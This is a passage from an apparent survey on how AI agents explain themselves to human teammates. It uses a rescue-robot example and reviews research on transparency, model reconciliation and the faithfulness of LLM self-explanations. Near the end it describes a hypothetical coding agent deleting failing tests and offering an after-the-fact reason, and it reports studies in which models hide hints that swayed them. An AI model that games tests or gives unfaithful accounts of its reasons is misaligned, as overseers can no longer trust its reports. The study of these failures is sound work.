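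Suppose that the robot, having turned back, offers to lead the rescuer to the far end through a service passage on its map. If the passage is open, they gain $B$ minutes over the route the rescuer already knows. If it is blocked, they lose $L$ minutes. Overriding the robot and taking the known route counts as zero. If $p$ is the probability that the robot is right, following it is better when

$$pB - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L}{B+L}.$$

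With a gain of 10 minutes and a loss of 30, the threshold is $30/40 = 0.75$. A rescuer who thinks the robot is right with probability 0.8 should follow it, for an average gain of 2 minutes. Now the rescuer learns that the map predates an aftershock, and $p$ drops to 0.6. Following the robot would lose 6 minutes on average, so the known route is better. (The rule of stepping in when the chance of a mistake is above one in ten, from the earlier discussion of reliance, is the same formula with $B = 2$ and $L = 18$.)

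The age of the map is the most important thing the robot could report by the decisional standard. It would count for little by the logical or conversational standard, because it has nothing to do with why the robot turned back and is not the robot's reason for proposing the passage. If one map in four is out of date, and the robot is right about 87% of the time with up-to-date maps, then $p$ is 0.8 for a rescuer who doesn't know the map's age. Telling the rescuer saves the team 6 minutes in one mission out of four, or a minute and a half per mission on average.

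A fact can also change the rescuer's estimate a great deal without mattering here, as when it lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.80 and the choice stays the same. A drop from 0.76 to 0.74 reverses the choice, but because $p$ is so close to the threshold, the mistake would waste only 24 seconds on average.

A rescuer in a smoky stairwell won't do this arithmetic, so the robot's explanation shouldn't require it. Miller's finding about causes and probabilities suggests that "the map is older than the aftershock" will probably help the rescuer more than "confidence 60%". The formula is more useful to the designer, who can work out in advance which facts are likely to move a rescuer across the threshold.

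Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations of AI advice improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI judges that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must either accept its answer unchecked or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and solve only the mazes where the AI went wrong. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

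Checking the path in the maze can confirm the AI's answer but can't disprove it, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. The usefulness of the check also depends on the question. Suppose the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to its chosen exit would not help much, since the person would still have to work out the other two paths. They expect that drawing all three would help.

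Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld review don't let people verify the AI's answer. They show which features most influenced the answer, which Fok and Weld argue rarely exposes a mistake. The reason behind a wrong answer can seem plausible, and a person may reject a correct answer because the AI reached it for a bad reason. Of the 29 published results they tabulate, five involved explanations that let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but there people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the outcomes had been published, and the verifiable tasks (mostly answering questions) also differed from the rest in other ways.

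The robot can sometimes offer something to verify, such as a photograph of the service passage taken since the aftershock, which might show at a glance whether the passage is open. A check that reveals this for certain is worth up to 6 minutes of the rescuer's time, both when $p$ is 0.8 and when it is 0.6. "The floor may not hold" is much harder to verify safely, since the obvious way is to stand on the floor. Fok and Weld's claim also seems too strong for this setting, because the news about the map improves the rescuer's choice without letting the rescuer verify anything. Their argument fits best where the person and the AI are looking at the same evidence.

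A more awkward problem for the decisional standard is that a false explanation can meet it. If the rescuer should stay out of the corridor because of the smoke but tends to ignore smoke, falsely saying "the floor is about to collapse" would produce the right choice. The standard therefore needs a separate requirement that the explanation be true.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

By the justificatory standard, an explanation is sufficient if it enables an affected person to contest the decision. Some people need an explanation for this purpose after the event, rather than to work with the agent. Suppose a resident at the far end of the corridor waited three more hours for help because the robot turned back. The resident may want to argue that the smoke sensor was faulty, that a limit of 0.7 was too cautious, or that the robot broke its own rule. "Smoke reading 0.9" is little help with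 any of these arguments because it doesn't even include the limit.

European law applies a standard of this kind to some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, mainly so that she could express her view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, and this is close to a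 contrastive explanation. A company also cannot refuse outright to explain by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

That right covers decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing of their data and affect them significantly. It wouldn't normally cover a robot's change of route, but its purpose still applies. The resident needs the rule, the limit, the recorded readings and probably some account of who chose 0.7 and why. The resident can wait a week for this, while the rescuer needs an explanation in less than a minute.

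### One turn, five explanations

The robot turned at a smoke reading of 0.9. The rescuer wants to know why it turned there and not at the door, and must decide whether to follow it into the service passage. The robot could report any of the following.

| Explanation | Standard it meets | Standard it fails | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smoke reading 0.9." | Logical | Situational | The rescuer doesn't learn that half the corridor is unsearched |
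| "Smoke was light at the door and is heavy here." | Conversational | Logical | "Heavy" could mean 0.65, at which the robot would have gone on |
| "Far half not searched. Smoke too thick for the camera. Back at the stairs in two minutes." | Situational | Decisional | The rescuer would still follow the robot into the passage |
| "The map of the service passage is older than the aftershock." | Decisional | Conversational | It does not address the turn |
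| A ten-page record with the rule, the limit, the readings and the reasons for the limit | Justificatory | Decisional | The rescuer has to choose before reading it |

A longer message could combine several of these. The first four would fit into half a minute of speech, which might be acceptable in a quiet corridor. But under the conversational standard, a message should have no needless additions, so each sentence that serves another purpose makes the message a worse answer to the rescuer's question and delays the sentence about the map.

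### Which standard should come first

Phillips and colleagues write in the NIST principles that "one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist". One reason, beyond differences in taste or expertise, is that each standard measures the explanation against something different. The logical standard compares it with the agent's rule, the conversational with a question, the situational with a person's picture of events, the decisional with a choice, and the justificatory with a possible complaint. Any of these can change while the others stay fixed. If the rescuer's gain from the passage rose from 10 minutes to 30, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the age of the map would no longer affect the choice, even though the robot's behaviour had not changed. Van Fraassen went further and argued that even an all-knowing being would have no complete explanation of an event, only all the information needed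 to answer particular questions about it.

That argument seems right, but a designer still has to decide what the robot reports first. The best answer is for a team to put the decisional standard first while it is working, because the rescuer has little time to make a choice that may be irreversible. The team can use the log to address the resident's complaint and the engineer's curiosity later, provided that the robot keeps one. The decisional standard also limits how much detail the designer should add, which the situational standard does not do by itself, because there is always more to know about a situation.

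Putting the decisional standard first has drawbacks. The robot has to estimate what the rescuer already believes and what is at stake for them, and in a damaged building both estimates will be rough. A designer who counts only the present decision will also leave out messages that don't change it but may improve later ones by teaching the rescuer how the robot behaves in smoke. An agent that selects whatever statement produces the best choice is close to one that manipulates its partner, so its statements must be true even when a false one would lead to a better choice. The resident is also owed reasons, even if they would change nobody's decision. The decisional standard should therefore govern what the robot reports in the moment, but not what it keeps on record.

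### When no explanation is needed

Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton suggest that explanations may bring no discernible benefit when the risks are negligible, or when everybody knows and accepts them. For example, a robot doesn't need to explain why it stepped around a chair. A teammate also doesn't usually need an explanation for an action they expected, because they have no other action in mind to compare it with.

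The threshold also implies that an explanation does nothing for the present decision if no fact the robot could report would take $p$ across it, or if the person has no alternative to choose. If the ceiling is coming down, "Get out" is enough, and the robot can give its reason outside. An explanation also adds nothing to the decision when the person can check the result directly, for example when a rescuer can see that the corridor is clear.

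The robot needs to report the age of its map only when the map is out of date, and the rescuer can then take silence as a sign that the map is current. But this works only if the rescuer knows that the robot would have reported an old map. Otherwise, the rescuer learns nothing from the silence and may follow the robot or overrule it for no good reason.

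## What a teammate needs to be told, and when

The robot could report hundreds of facts, including the age of its map, its position, its battery level, its planned route and the routes it rejected. NIST requires an explanation to be meaningful to its audience but doesn't specify which facts a designer should choose. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, offer more definite answers. They often start from situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into the three levels that the situational standard uses: perception, comprehension and projection. The idea first drew attention in aviation, when automation spread through cockpits and pilots had to keep track of what the aircraft was doing by itself.

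### Actions, reasons and outcomes

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, turn the three levels into a list of what an agent should disclose. Suppose the rescuer and the robot now have to reach a room at the far end of the east wing. The robot finds rubble across the corridor and heads for the service passage instead. Under the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, it could report:

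- **Level 1, its current state, goals and proposed actions:** "Leaving the east corridor. Going to the far room by the service passage."
- **Level 2, its reasoning and the constraints it considered:** "Rubble blocks the corridor, and I can't climb it."
- **Level 3, the outcomes it projects and their uncertainty:** "Nine minutes to the far room if the passage is open. My map of it is older than the aftershock."

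Chen and colleagues call all of this transparency, including the reasons, but *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) uses the word in its narrow sense.

In Endsley's scheme, each level of awareness builds on the one before, since a person who hasn't noticed the rubble can't understand what it means for the route. The levels of the SAT model don't depend on each other in this way, because an agent can report an outcome without giving its reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. The rescuer can decide whether to follow the robot without hearing about the rubble, but leaving out the reason makes the robot harder to correct. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper on the model, describes an agent that plans around three constraints,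 one of which doesn't matter. An operator who can see the constraints can tell the agent to ignore that one. Likewise, a rescuer who hears about the rubble may know that it is loose plasterboard, which two people could move in a minute.

Level 2 can be shown with graphics instead of sentences. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, the icon for each unmanned vehicle on a map is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.

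Uncertainty is the hardest part to convey. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues lean towards ranges and graphics over single numbers, though they say the literature is "anything but clear" on what works best. They also advise military designers to present the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. That advice is questionable here, since an agent could describe the same passage as "probably open" or "may be blocked", and choosing the wording for its effect comes close to manipulation. It is better for the agent to give both outcomes, as in "Nine minutes if the passage is open, twenty if I have to turn back."

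### Working back from the person's decisions

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) starts from what the person needs to know, whereas the SAT model starts from what the agent has to disclose. SAFE-AI also has three levels. The first covers what the system did or is doing, and the second covers why, and what that means for its goals. The third covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for a different outcome. The SAT model includes predictions but not these "what if" cases, which can be very useful to a teammate. For example, an agent might say, "If you can open the office door, I can be there in six minutes."

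To find out what a role requires, Sanneman and Shah use Endsley's goal-directed task analysis. The designer lists a person's main goals, breaks them into sub-goals and lists the decisions that each sub-goal involves. For each decision, the designer then writes down what the person must perceive, understand and project. Sanneman and Shah's own example is a planetary rover looking for water, with an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its experiments. They give each only the information that person needs. For the damaged building, the analysis might produce this:

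| Person and decision | Perceive | Understand | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuer: follow the robot or find another way? | Where the robot is and which routes are blocked | Why it can't use the corridor | When it will arrive, and whether the passage may be blocked |
| Commander outside: send a second team? | Which rooms nobody has searched | Whether access or time is holding up the search | When the search will finish |
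| Technician: bring the robot out? | Battery level and sensor faults | What is draining the battery | Whether the robot has enough charge to return |

The table can also supply the questions for a test. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze a simulated mission at random moments, question the participants and compare their answers with the truth. Sanneman and Shah would ask the rover's engineer for the current battery level, the power needed to reach the next site, and whether the charge will cover both the journey and the work there. An engineer who knows the first two could in principle work out the third, but people often can't do the calculations in the time available, so it makes sense for the agent to do them. The test shows whether people took in the information, but not whether the designer chose the right information. If the task analysis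 missed a decision, people could score perfectly and still lack what they need to make it.

The two schemes agree on the broad content but sort it differently. The SAT model puts the agent's goals at level 1. Sanneman and Shah put them at level 2, because a goal can explain an action. They put the agent's current plan at level 3, because people can use it to predict what will happen next. "Going to the far room by the service passage" is therefore level 1 in one scheme and level 3 in the other. This difference won't matter to the rescuer, but it matters when comparing experiments, because "level 1 only" can mean different things.

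Sanneman and Shah regard the schemes as complementary, because a designer can take the SAT model's list and select from it by role. Selection is the harder job, and their method is close to the decisional standard because it includes only the information that some decision requires. However, the designer can only establish in advance that the rescuer needs to know about blocked routes. The robot still has to work out which routes matter on a given day.

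### The task, the agent and the team

SAT and SAFE-AI mostly concern the agent. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, distinguishes awareness of the taskwork, of the agent and of the teamwork. The robot might support them like this:

- **Taskwork:** "Nobody has searched the far room."
- **Agent:** "My camera is clear, and I have forty minutes of battery."
- **Teamwork:** "I'm taking the far room. The rooms by the stairwell are still yours."

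A shift in responsibilities within a team is easy to miss because it can happen without any visible sign. In one of Verhagen's simulated firefighting experiments, participants worked with two agents, each of which divided morally sensitive decisions between itself and the human. One agent left about 71% of these decisions to the human and the other left 19%, yet only 53% of the participants Verhagen questioned had noticed a difference.

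The National Academies committee points out that information needs to reach the person whose job depends on it, not just somebody on the team. If the robot tells only the commander that it is taking the far room, the rescuer may go there too.

### Generating the content

These schemes specify kinds of information, but a program still has to work out the particular sentences. Three methods do this in different ways.

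The first kind of explanation answers a contrastive question, such as "Why the service passage and not the offices?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner has to find a route through the offices, and the robot reports how the result compares with its original plan. The new route might be slower, or there might be none because the office door is jammed. This works well when the person asks a good question, but a rescuer who doesn't ask gets no explanation.

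The second method, model reconciliation, starts from what the person already believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a plan usually puzzles people because their model of the task differs from the agent's. The agent should therefore correct their model, but only enough for the plan to make sense.

Let $M^R$ be the robot's model and $M^H$ the rescuer's model, as far as the robot knows it. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest in $M^R$. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns $M^H$ into an updated model $\hat{M}$, and it is complete if the robot's plan is also the cheapest there:

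$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, \hat{M})$$

Every correction must agree with $M^R$, so the robot can omit information but can't invent it. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that meets the condition.

Suppose the rescuer's floor plan shows three ways to the far room: the corridor (4 minutes), the offices (6) and the service passage (9). The robot has found six things that aren't on the plan. Rubble blocks the corridor, the office door is jammed, and part of the lobby wall has fallen, which opens a 7-minute route, but a beam lies across the gap. A storeroom has also flooded, and the lights on the west stairs are out. The robot chooses the service passage. This is how long each route takes, in minutes, according to the rescuer's model as the rescuer learns more:

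| What the rescuer learns | Corridor | Offices | Lobby gap | Service passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | no route | 9 |
| Rubble | blocked | 6 | no route | 9 |
| Rubble and jammed door | blocked | blocked | no route | 9 |
| Rubble, jammed door and gap | blocked | blocked | 7 | 9 |
| Rubble, jammed door, gap and beam | blocked | blocked | blocked | 9 |

"Rubble blocks the corridor" is true and relevant, but it doesn't explain why the robot didn't go through the offices. "Rubble blocks the corridor, and the office door is jammed" is the minimally complete explanation, and it omits four of the six differences. If the rescuer had asked only "Why not the corridor?", the first explanation would have been enough.

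As the fourth row shows, the explanation fails if another team radios that there is a gap in the lobby wall, because the robot's plan then looks two minutes too slow. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second kind of explanation, called minimally monotonic, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about the differences. Here it would include the beam from the start. But the beam is one more fact to take in, and the rescuer needs it only if somebody mentions the gap, so on a short mission the robot should probably wait until then to explain it.

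How much the method shortens explanations depends on the problem. In test problems about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues gave the two models ten differences, and the minimally complete explanations contained only two or three. In delivery problems with five differences, the explanations contained four or five. The search can also be slow. It took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. The time grew exponentially with the number of differences, and a damaged building may contain hundreds, so the search could be too slow even on today's faster computers.

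Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea with people in a mock search and rescue task. In the first study, participants played the robot and explained its plans by correcting a teammate's faulty map. With no limit on how much they could say, most passed on every difference. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most produced minimally complete explanations. In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's plans were the best available, and those who requested explanations usually judged correctly. The results show that people can use this kind of explanation, but not how much it helps, because they don't include how well people judged the same plans without explanations.

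*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that the same plan can have several minimal explanations, and that people value them differently even though they are equivalent in theory.

The corridor example also shows a more serious problem: model reconciliation can't reveal a mistake that both parties share. The robot's model and the person's both show the service passage as open, so there is no difference to correct, and the robot never mentions that its map is older than the aftershock. Reconciliation explains why the plan is best according to the robot's model, but that doesn't necessarily help the person decide well. The robot also has to report its uncertainty, which is part of level 3 of the SAT model.

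The rescuer may also need to correct the robot. If the rescuer has a crowbar and can open the office door in a minute, the route through the offices takes seven minutes and the robot should change its plan. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this negotiation but don't model it. They also assume that the robot knows the rescuer's model and that the rescuer can plan as well as the robot, neither of which is likely in a stairwell.

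Both contrastive explanation and model reconciliation need an explicit model of the task. A robot that learned by trial and error may have only a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The third method is to summarise the policy, and Sanneman and Shah describe two examples. Amir and Amir (2018) select important situations and show what the agent does in each and what happens next. One reasonable measure of importance is how much the choice of action matters. At the edge of a weak floor, the best and worst actions lead to very different results, so the summary should include that situation and can skip an empty hallway. Hayes and Shah (2017) let people ask when the agent takes a given action ("When do you turn back?") and what it will do in a given situation ("What will you do if the smoke gets thicker?").

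Summaries like these are most useful before a mission, when people have time to watch them. They can show the rescuer how the robot tends to behave in smoke, but not why it turned back on a particular occasion. A dozen clips may also leave out a situation that comes up during the mission.

### Before, during or after

The National Academies committee expects that in fast-moving situations people will mostly rely on a real-time display, while explanations improve the understanding they bring to the next mission. In a talk, Endsley adds that displays should cover the future as well as the present. The committee also reports that some researchers think real-time displays will become more important as AI systems learn, because people's understanding of them will keep going out of date. Others think people in demanding military settings are too busy to assess an AI while it works, and need the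 information in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards.

Both positions make sense for long explanations, but "Rubble blocks the corridor" takes two seconds to say and gives a reason. The timing should depend on what the person can still change. A robot should give its reasons before a step that it can't undo, even if that means waiting for an answer. While it is moving, it should report only what could affect somebody's next choice, and it can give the full account afterwards.

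An account given afterwards can also be shorter, leaving out facts the teammate could infer from watching the robot. If the rescuer thought a corridor was blocked but then watched the robot drive through it, they can work out that it was clear. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that participants who played the robot sometimes left out such facts.

The robot could avoid explaining by doing what the person expects, but this can be inefficient. In the 2018 study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations with 2.5 corrections on average. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that already looked best on the human's map needed none but cost 16, nearly three times as much as the robot's best plans. Explaining for a few seconds is usually better than taking a detour, unless the person is too busy to listen and the detour is short.

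### How much, and who starts

Sanneman and Shah distinguish the load of a single message from the load of all the messages over time. A robot that talks for five seconds every half minute takes up a sixth of the rescuer's listening time, even though each remark is short. The channel matters too, because people can process speech and images partly in parallel. A rescuer watching the ceiling can still listen, while one on the radio would do better with a light or a map.

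Giving people more information can sometimes save them work. Chen and colleagues note that a fuller display takes more reading but can spare people calculations, such as working out whether the battery will last. Sanneman and Shah cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which completeness helped people's accuracy and trust more than brevity did. Model reconciliation sensibly balances the two by using the shortest message that is still complete, although "complete" there means only that the message justifies the plan.

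The designer also has to decide whether the robot gives information unprompted or only on request. Kong and colleagues describe a hybrid, a basic display with explanations on demand. Verhagen built a firefighting robot that lets its operator adjust how much it explains. The robot proposes three destinations and the operator picks one. A map marks the three best and three worst options, and a chart shows the factors behind each, such as travel time and distance to a door or a victim. The operator can hide the worst options, the scores or the chart's labels, and bring them back later. The firefighters Verhagen consulted had asked for decision support with visual explanations, which they preferred to a fully autonomous robot.

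Requests aren't a reliable guide to what people need, though. In the second 2018 study, participants lost 5 points for each explanation they requested and earned 50 for a correct judgement. They still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. They also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so the number of requests depended on temperament as well as need. It is worse when people need an explanation but don't know to ask for it, as when a rescuer doesn't know that the map is old. The robot should therefore volunteer anything that could change the person's choice and keep the rest available on request.

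### Agents that work unwatched

Some language-model agents now work on a task for hours while the person who assigned it does something else and reads a summary at the end. The programming agents that Zhu and colleagues describe suit this arrangement. The person reading that summary has more time than the rescuer but has seen none of the work.

When someone was away while an agent worked, the agent's summary must include any assumptions that could affect whether they accept the result. A rescuer who watches a robot drive through a corridor can infer that the corridor is clear, but a programmer who sees only a finished change can't infer what the agent assumed. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a web page and comes back six hours later. The programmer might accept the change if the summary said only, "The page loads twice as fast, and all tests pass," but might reject it if the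 summary added, "I removed two tests that failed, because I assumed that nobody uses the old login page."

Model reconciliation suggests a way to select that sentence, although language models don't usually provide the explicit task model that its algorithms need. The summary should focus on where the programmer's understanding of the project is now wrong and correcting it could change the decision. A list of forty edited files is a poor substitute, for the same reason that the robot shouldn't recite all six differences.

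An agent should raise some assumptions before its final summary. Suppose an interruption takes ten minutes of the programmer's time, and finding out at the end that the assumption about the login page was wrong would waste an hour. The agent should stop and ask if the chance of being wrong is more than one in six. Below that, it can carry on and list the assumption at the end. If it is about to delete customer data, the possible loss is so large that it should ask even when it is nearly certain.

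The agent may estimate that chance poorly, and its understanding of the work can become less accurate over a long run, which Chaduvula and colleagues linked to failure. Any such errors would carry over into its summary, so each important line should link to the log entry or changed file behind it. The programmer could then check the two deleted tests without reading six hours of logs.

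## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A link to the log lets the programmer confirm that the agent deleted two tests, but it doesn't show why. The agent may have deleted them because it assumed that nobody uses the old login page, or it may have deleted them because that was the quickest way to a clean result and added the assumption afterwards. In the second case, the agent's summary fails on explanation accuracy, which most researchers on language models call faithfulness.

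### Four situations behind one message

Suppose one program plans the robot's route and a separate language model writes its messages. The robot turns back and reports, "The floor may not hold." The action can be right or wrong and the reason true or false, so the rescuer could be in any of four situations:

| Action | Stated reason | What happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | The floor is weak, and the robot turned because its wheel sensors registered movement | The rescuer keeps off the floor and can expect the same behaviour at the next weak floor |
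| Right | False | The floor is weak, but the robot turned because its battery was low | The rescuer is safe today, but may later follow a fully charged robot onto a weak floor |
| Wrong | True | The floor is sound, but a passing truck shook the wheel sensors | A rescuer who noticed the truck can send the robot back in |
| Wrong | False | The floor is sound, and the robot turned because it mistook a shadow for a wall | The rescuer checks the floor, finds nothing wrong and sends the robot in, and it turns back again |

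A false reason is hardest to notice when the action is right, because nothing goes wrong at the time. Inspecting the floor wouldn't expose it either, because the floor really is weak. The message describes the building correctly but misstates why the robot turned back. The rescuer needs to know whether the robot would still have turned back if the floor had been firm.

### Changing the cited factor

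The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change only the factor it cites and see whether the agent acts differently. How well this works depends on how the agent reaches its decisions and where its explanations come from.

A stated reason is easiest to check when people can read the decision rule. For example, a robot might turn back when smoke is thick or its battery is low. Its software can report which condition applied, and an engineer can test a report of thick smoke by replaying the run in a simulator with less smoke. If the battery was also low, the robot will still turn back, and the engineer might conclude that smoke played no part even if the software acted on it. Tracing the software's steps would show which condition it acted on.

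Some language-model systems share this advantage. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, the model translates a question into program code, and running the code produces the answer. The code is a faithful account of how the system got from the translation to the answer, but not of why the model translated the question that way. The method doesn't work for open-ended problems that can't be written as code.

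A large neural network has no readable rule, so designers often fit a second, simpler model to its behaviour. LIME fits one around a single case. Other methods delete or mask parts of the input and measure how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes explanations in general as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations. A second model can closely match the network's behaviour yet rely on the wrong factor. Suppose the robot's network responds to heat, but thick smoke nearly always comes with heat. A second model based on smoke will predict almost every turn correctly. Only a replay with the smoke removed and the heat unchanged would reveal the mistake.

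Such replays can include situations that never occur. If the network has never been given a case of thick smoke in a freezing corridor, its response to one reveals little about how it behaves in real buildings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by comparing real records, such as those of two heart patients who differ in only one or two respects.

A language-model agent can state its reasons in a chain of thought before it acts or in an explanation afterwards. Both are generated text, and fluent text is weak evidence of accuracy. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) makes the usual distinction between a faithful explanation and a plausible one, which merely sounds reasonable to people.

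*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the test into a definition. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the model's decision. The tester adds one factor $\Delta$ to the prompt, and the model produces a new decision $Y'$ and an explanation $Z'$. The explanation is faithful with respect to that factor if

$$\Delta \text{ appears in } Z' \iff Y' \neq Y.$$

Suppose the tester adds "The commander dislikes this corridor" to the robot's instructions. If the robot now turns back, leaving the commander out of its explanation would be unfaithful. If it goes on as before, so would citing the commander's view as a reason. The tester should repeat the run several times, because a language model's decisions can vary by chance.

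The tester may also be examining a slightly different decision from the one the model would have made without being asked to explain itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are poorly suited to self-explanations, partly because asking for one can lower the model's performance on the task.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) tests agents that work in many steps by changing their reasoning instead of the prompt. It replaces one step with a thought that contradicts the original, reruns the agent from that point, and compares the results. If the robot's log contains "The floor is weak" and the robot still turns back after the tester changes this to "The floor is firm", that step probably didn't cause it to turn back.

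### How often language models give the real reason

In the best-known experiments, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with a hint towards one answer, then look at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. A faithful explanation would mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (not the Chen of the SAT model) did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was also longer than the faithful reasoning, so greater length does not indicate that an explanation is faithful.

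Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases.

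These rates come mainly from the chain of thought, which a busy teammate won't read. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, the words appeared in both places in 32.4%, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which disclosed hints most often in the first paper, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not its answer 92.5% of the time. A rescuer who heard only that model's final message would almost never learn about the hint.

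The percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. When the hint was a professor's opinion, related words appeared in 97.6% of cases, but the language model that judged the reasoning in the first paper found an acknowledgement in only 53.9%. A model can mention the professor without attributing its answer to the professor's opinion. The finding that models often omit a decisive influence is much more certain than any single rate.

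A model may also mention some kinds of influence more often than others. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A teammate who doesn't know that an agent had a helpful hint will overestimate how well it would do without one.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) comes closer to a robot's work than multiple-choice questions do. It has a language model choose between two actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. On 400 such choices, the trained model was right 86.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 80.75% when it didn't, so the reasoning had some influence, but the model could do most of the task without it. The researchers also inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed it 81.75% of the time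 and the trained one only 28.25%. The training made the agent harder to mislead, but it also made the agent's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do, because the agent more often acts against that reasoning when it is bad.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested stated reasons directly by asking models to name a change to the input that would reverse their own decision. Larger models more often named changes that worked. Prompts that guided the models with rationales produced smaller changes that better matched the evidence people would cite, but those changes reversed the decision less often. A designer who chose a prompt by how sensible its explanations looked would therefore have got explanations that were less often correct.

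Training can also make a model's stated reasons more correct without necessarily making them more faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene and gives a type of intervention as its reason. Training raised agreement between the stated type and the correct one from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. But before the model began to write, its internal representations showed little sign of the reason it later stated. The model seems to have put the reason together as it wrote.

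### What false explanations do to people

In *Don’t Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether incorrect explanations do harm when the advice itself is correct. They split 160 people into four groups of 40 and asked them to classify pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six pictures alone, then 12 under their group's condition, then six more alone. For the middle 12, one group had no help, and the other three received correct advice from GPT-4o with no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible in the picture but attached them to the wrong style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

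| Group | Accuracy on the 12 pictures | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was helping them, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, even though the AI gave both groups the right answer every time. The gap was less than one picture in 12. Afterwards, the people given incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people given advice without explanations. This is the experiment's best evidence that false reasons damage understanding.

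The evidence that incorrect explanations damage skill is weaker. When people later worked alone, their accuracy was nine points lower if they had read incorrect explanations rather than correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a test of six pictures is a coarse measure. People who read incorrect explanations still improved by 11.2 points between the first and last tests. Correct explanations didn't produce better descriptions than advice alone either, so the safest conclusion is that a wrong reason can be worse than none. Participants gave little sign of noticing the problem, as their average trust rating was 47.1% with incorrect explanations and 48.8% with correct ones.

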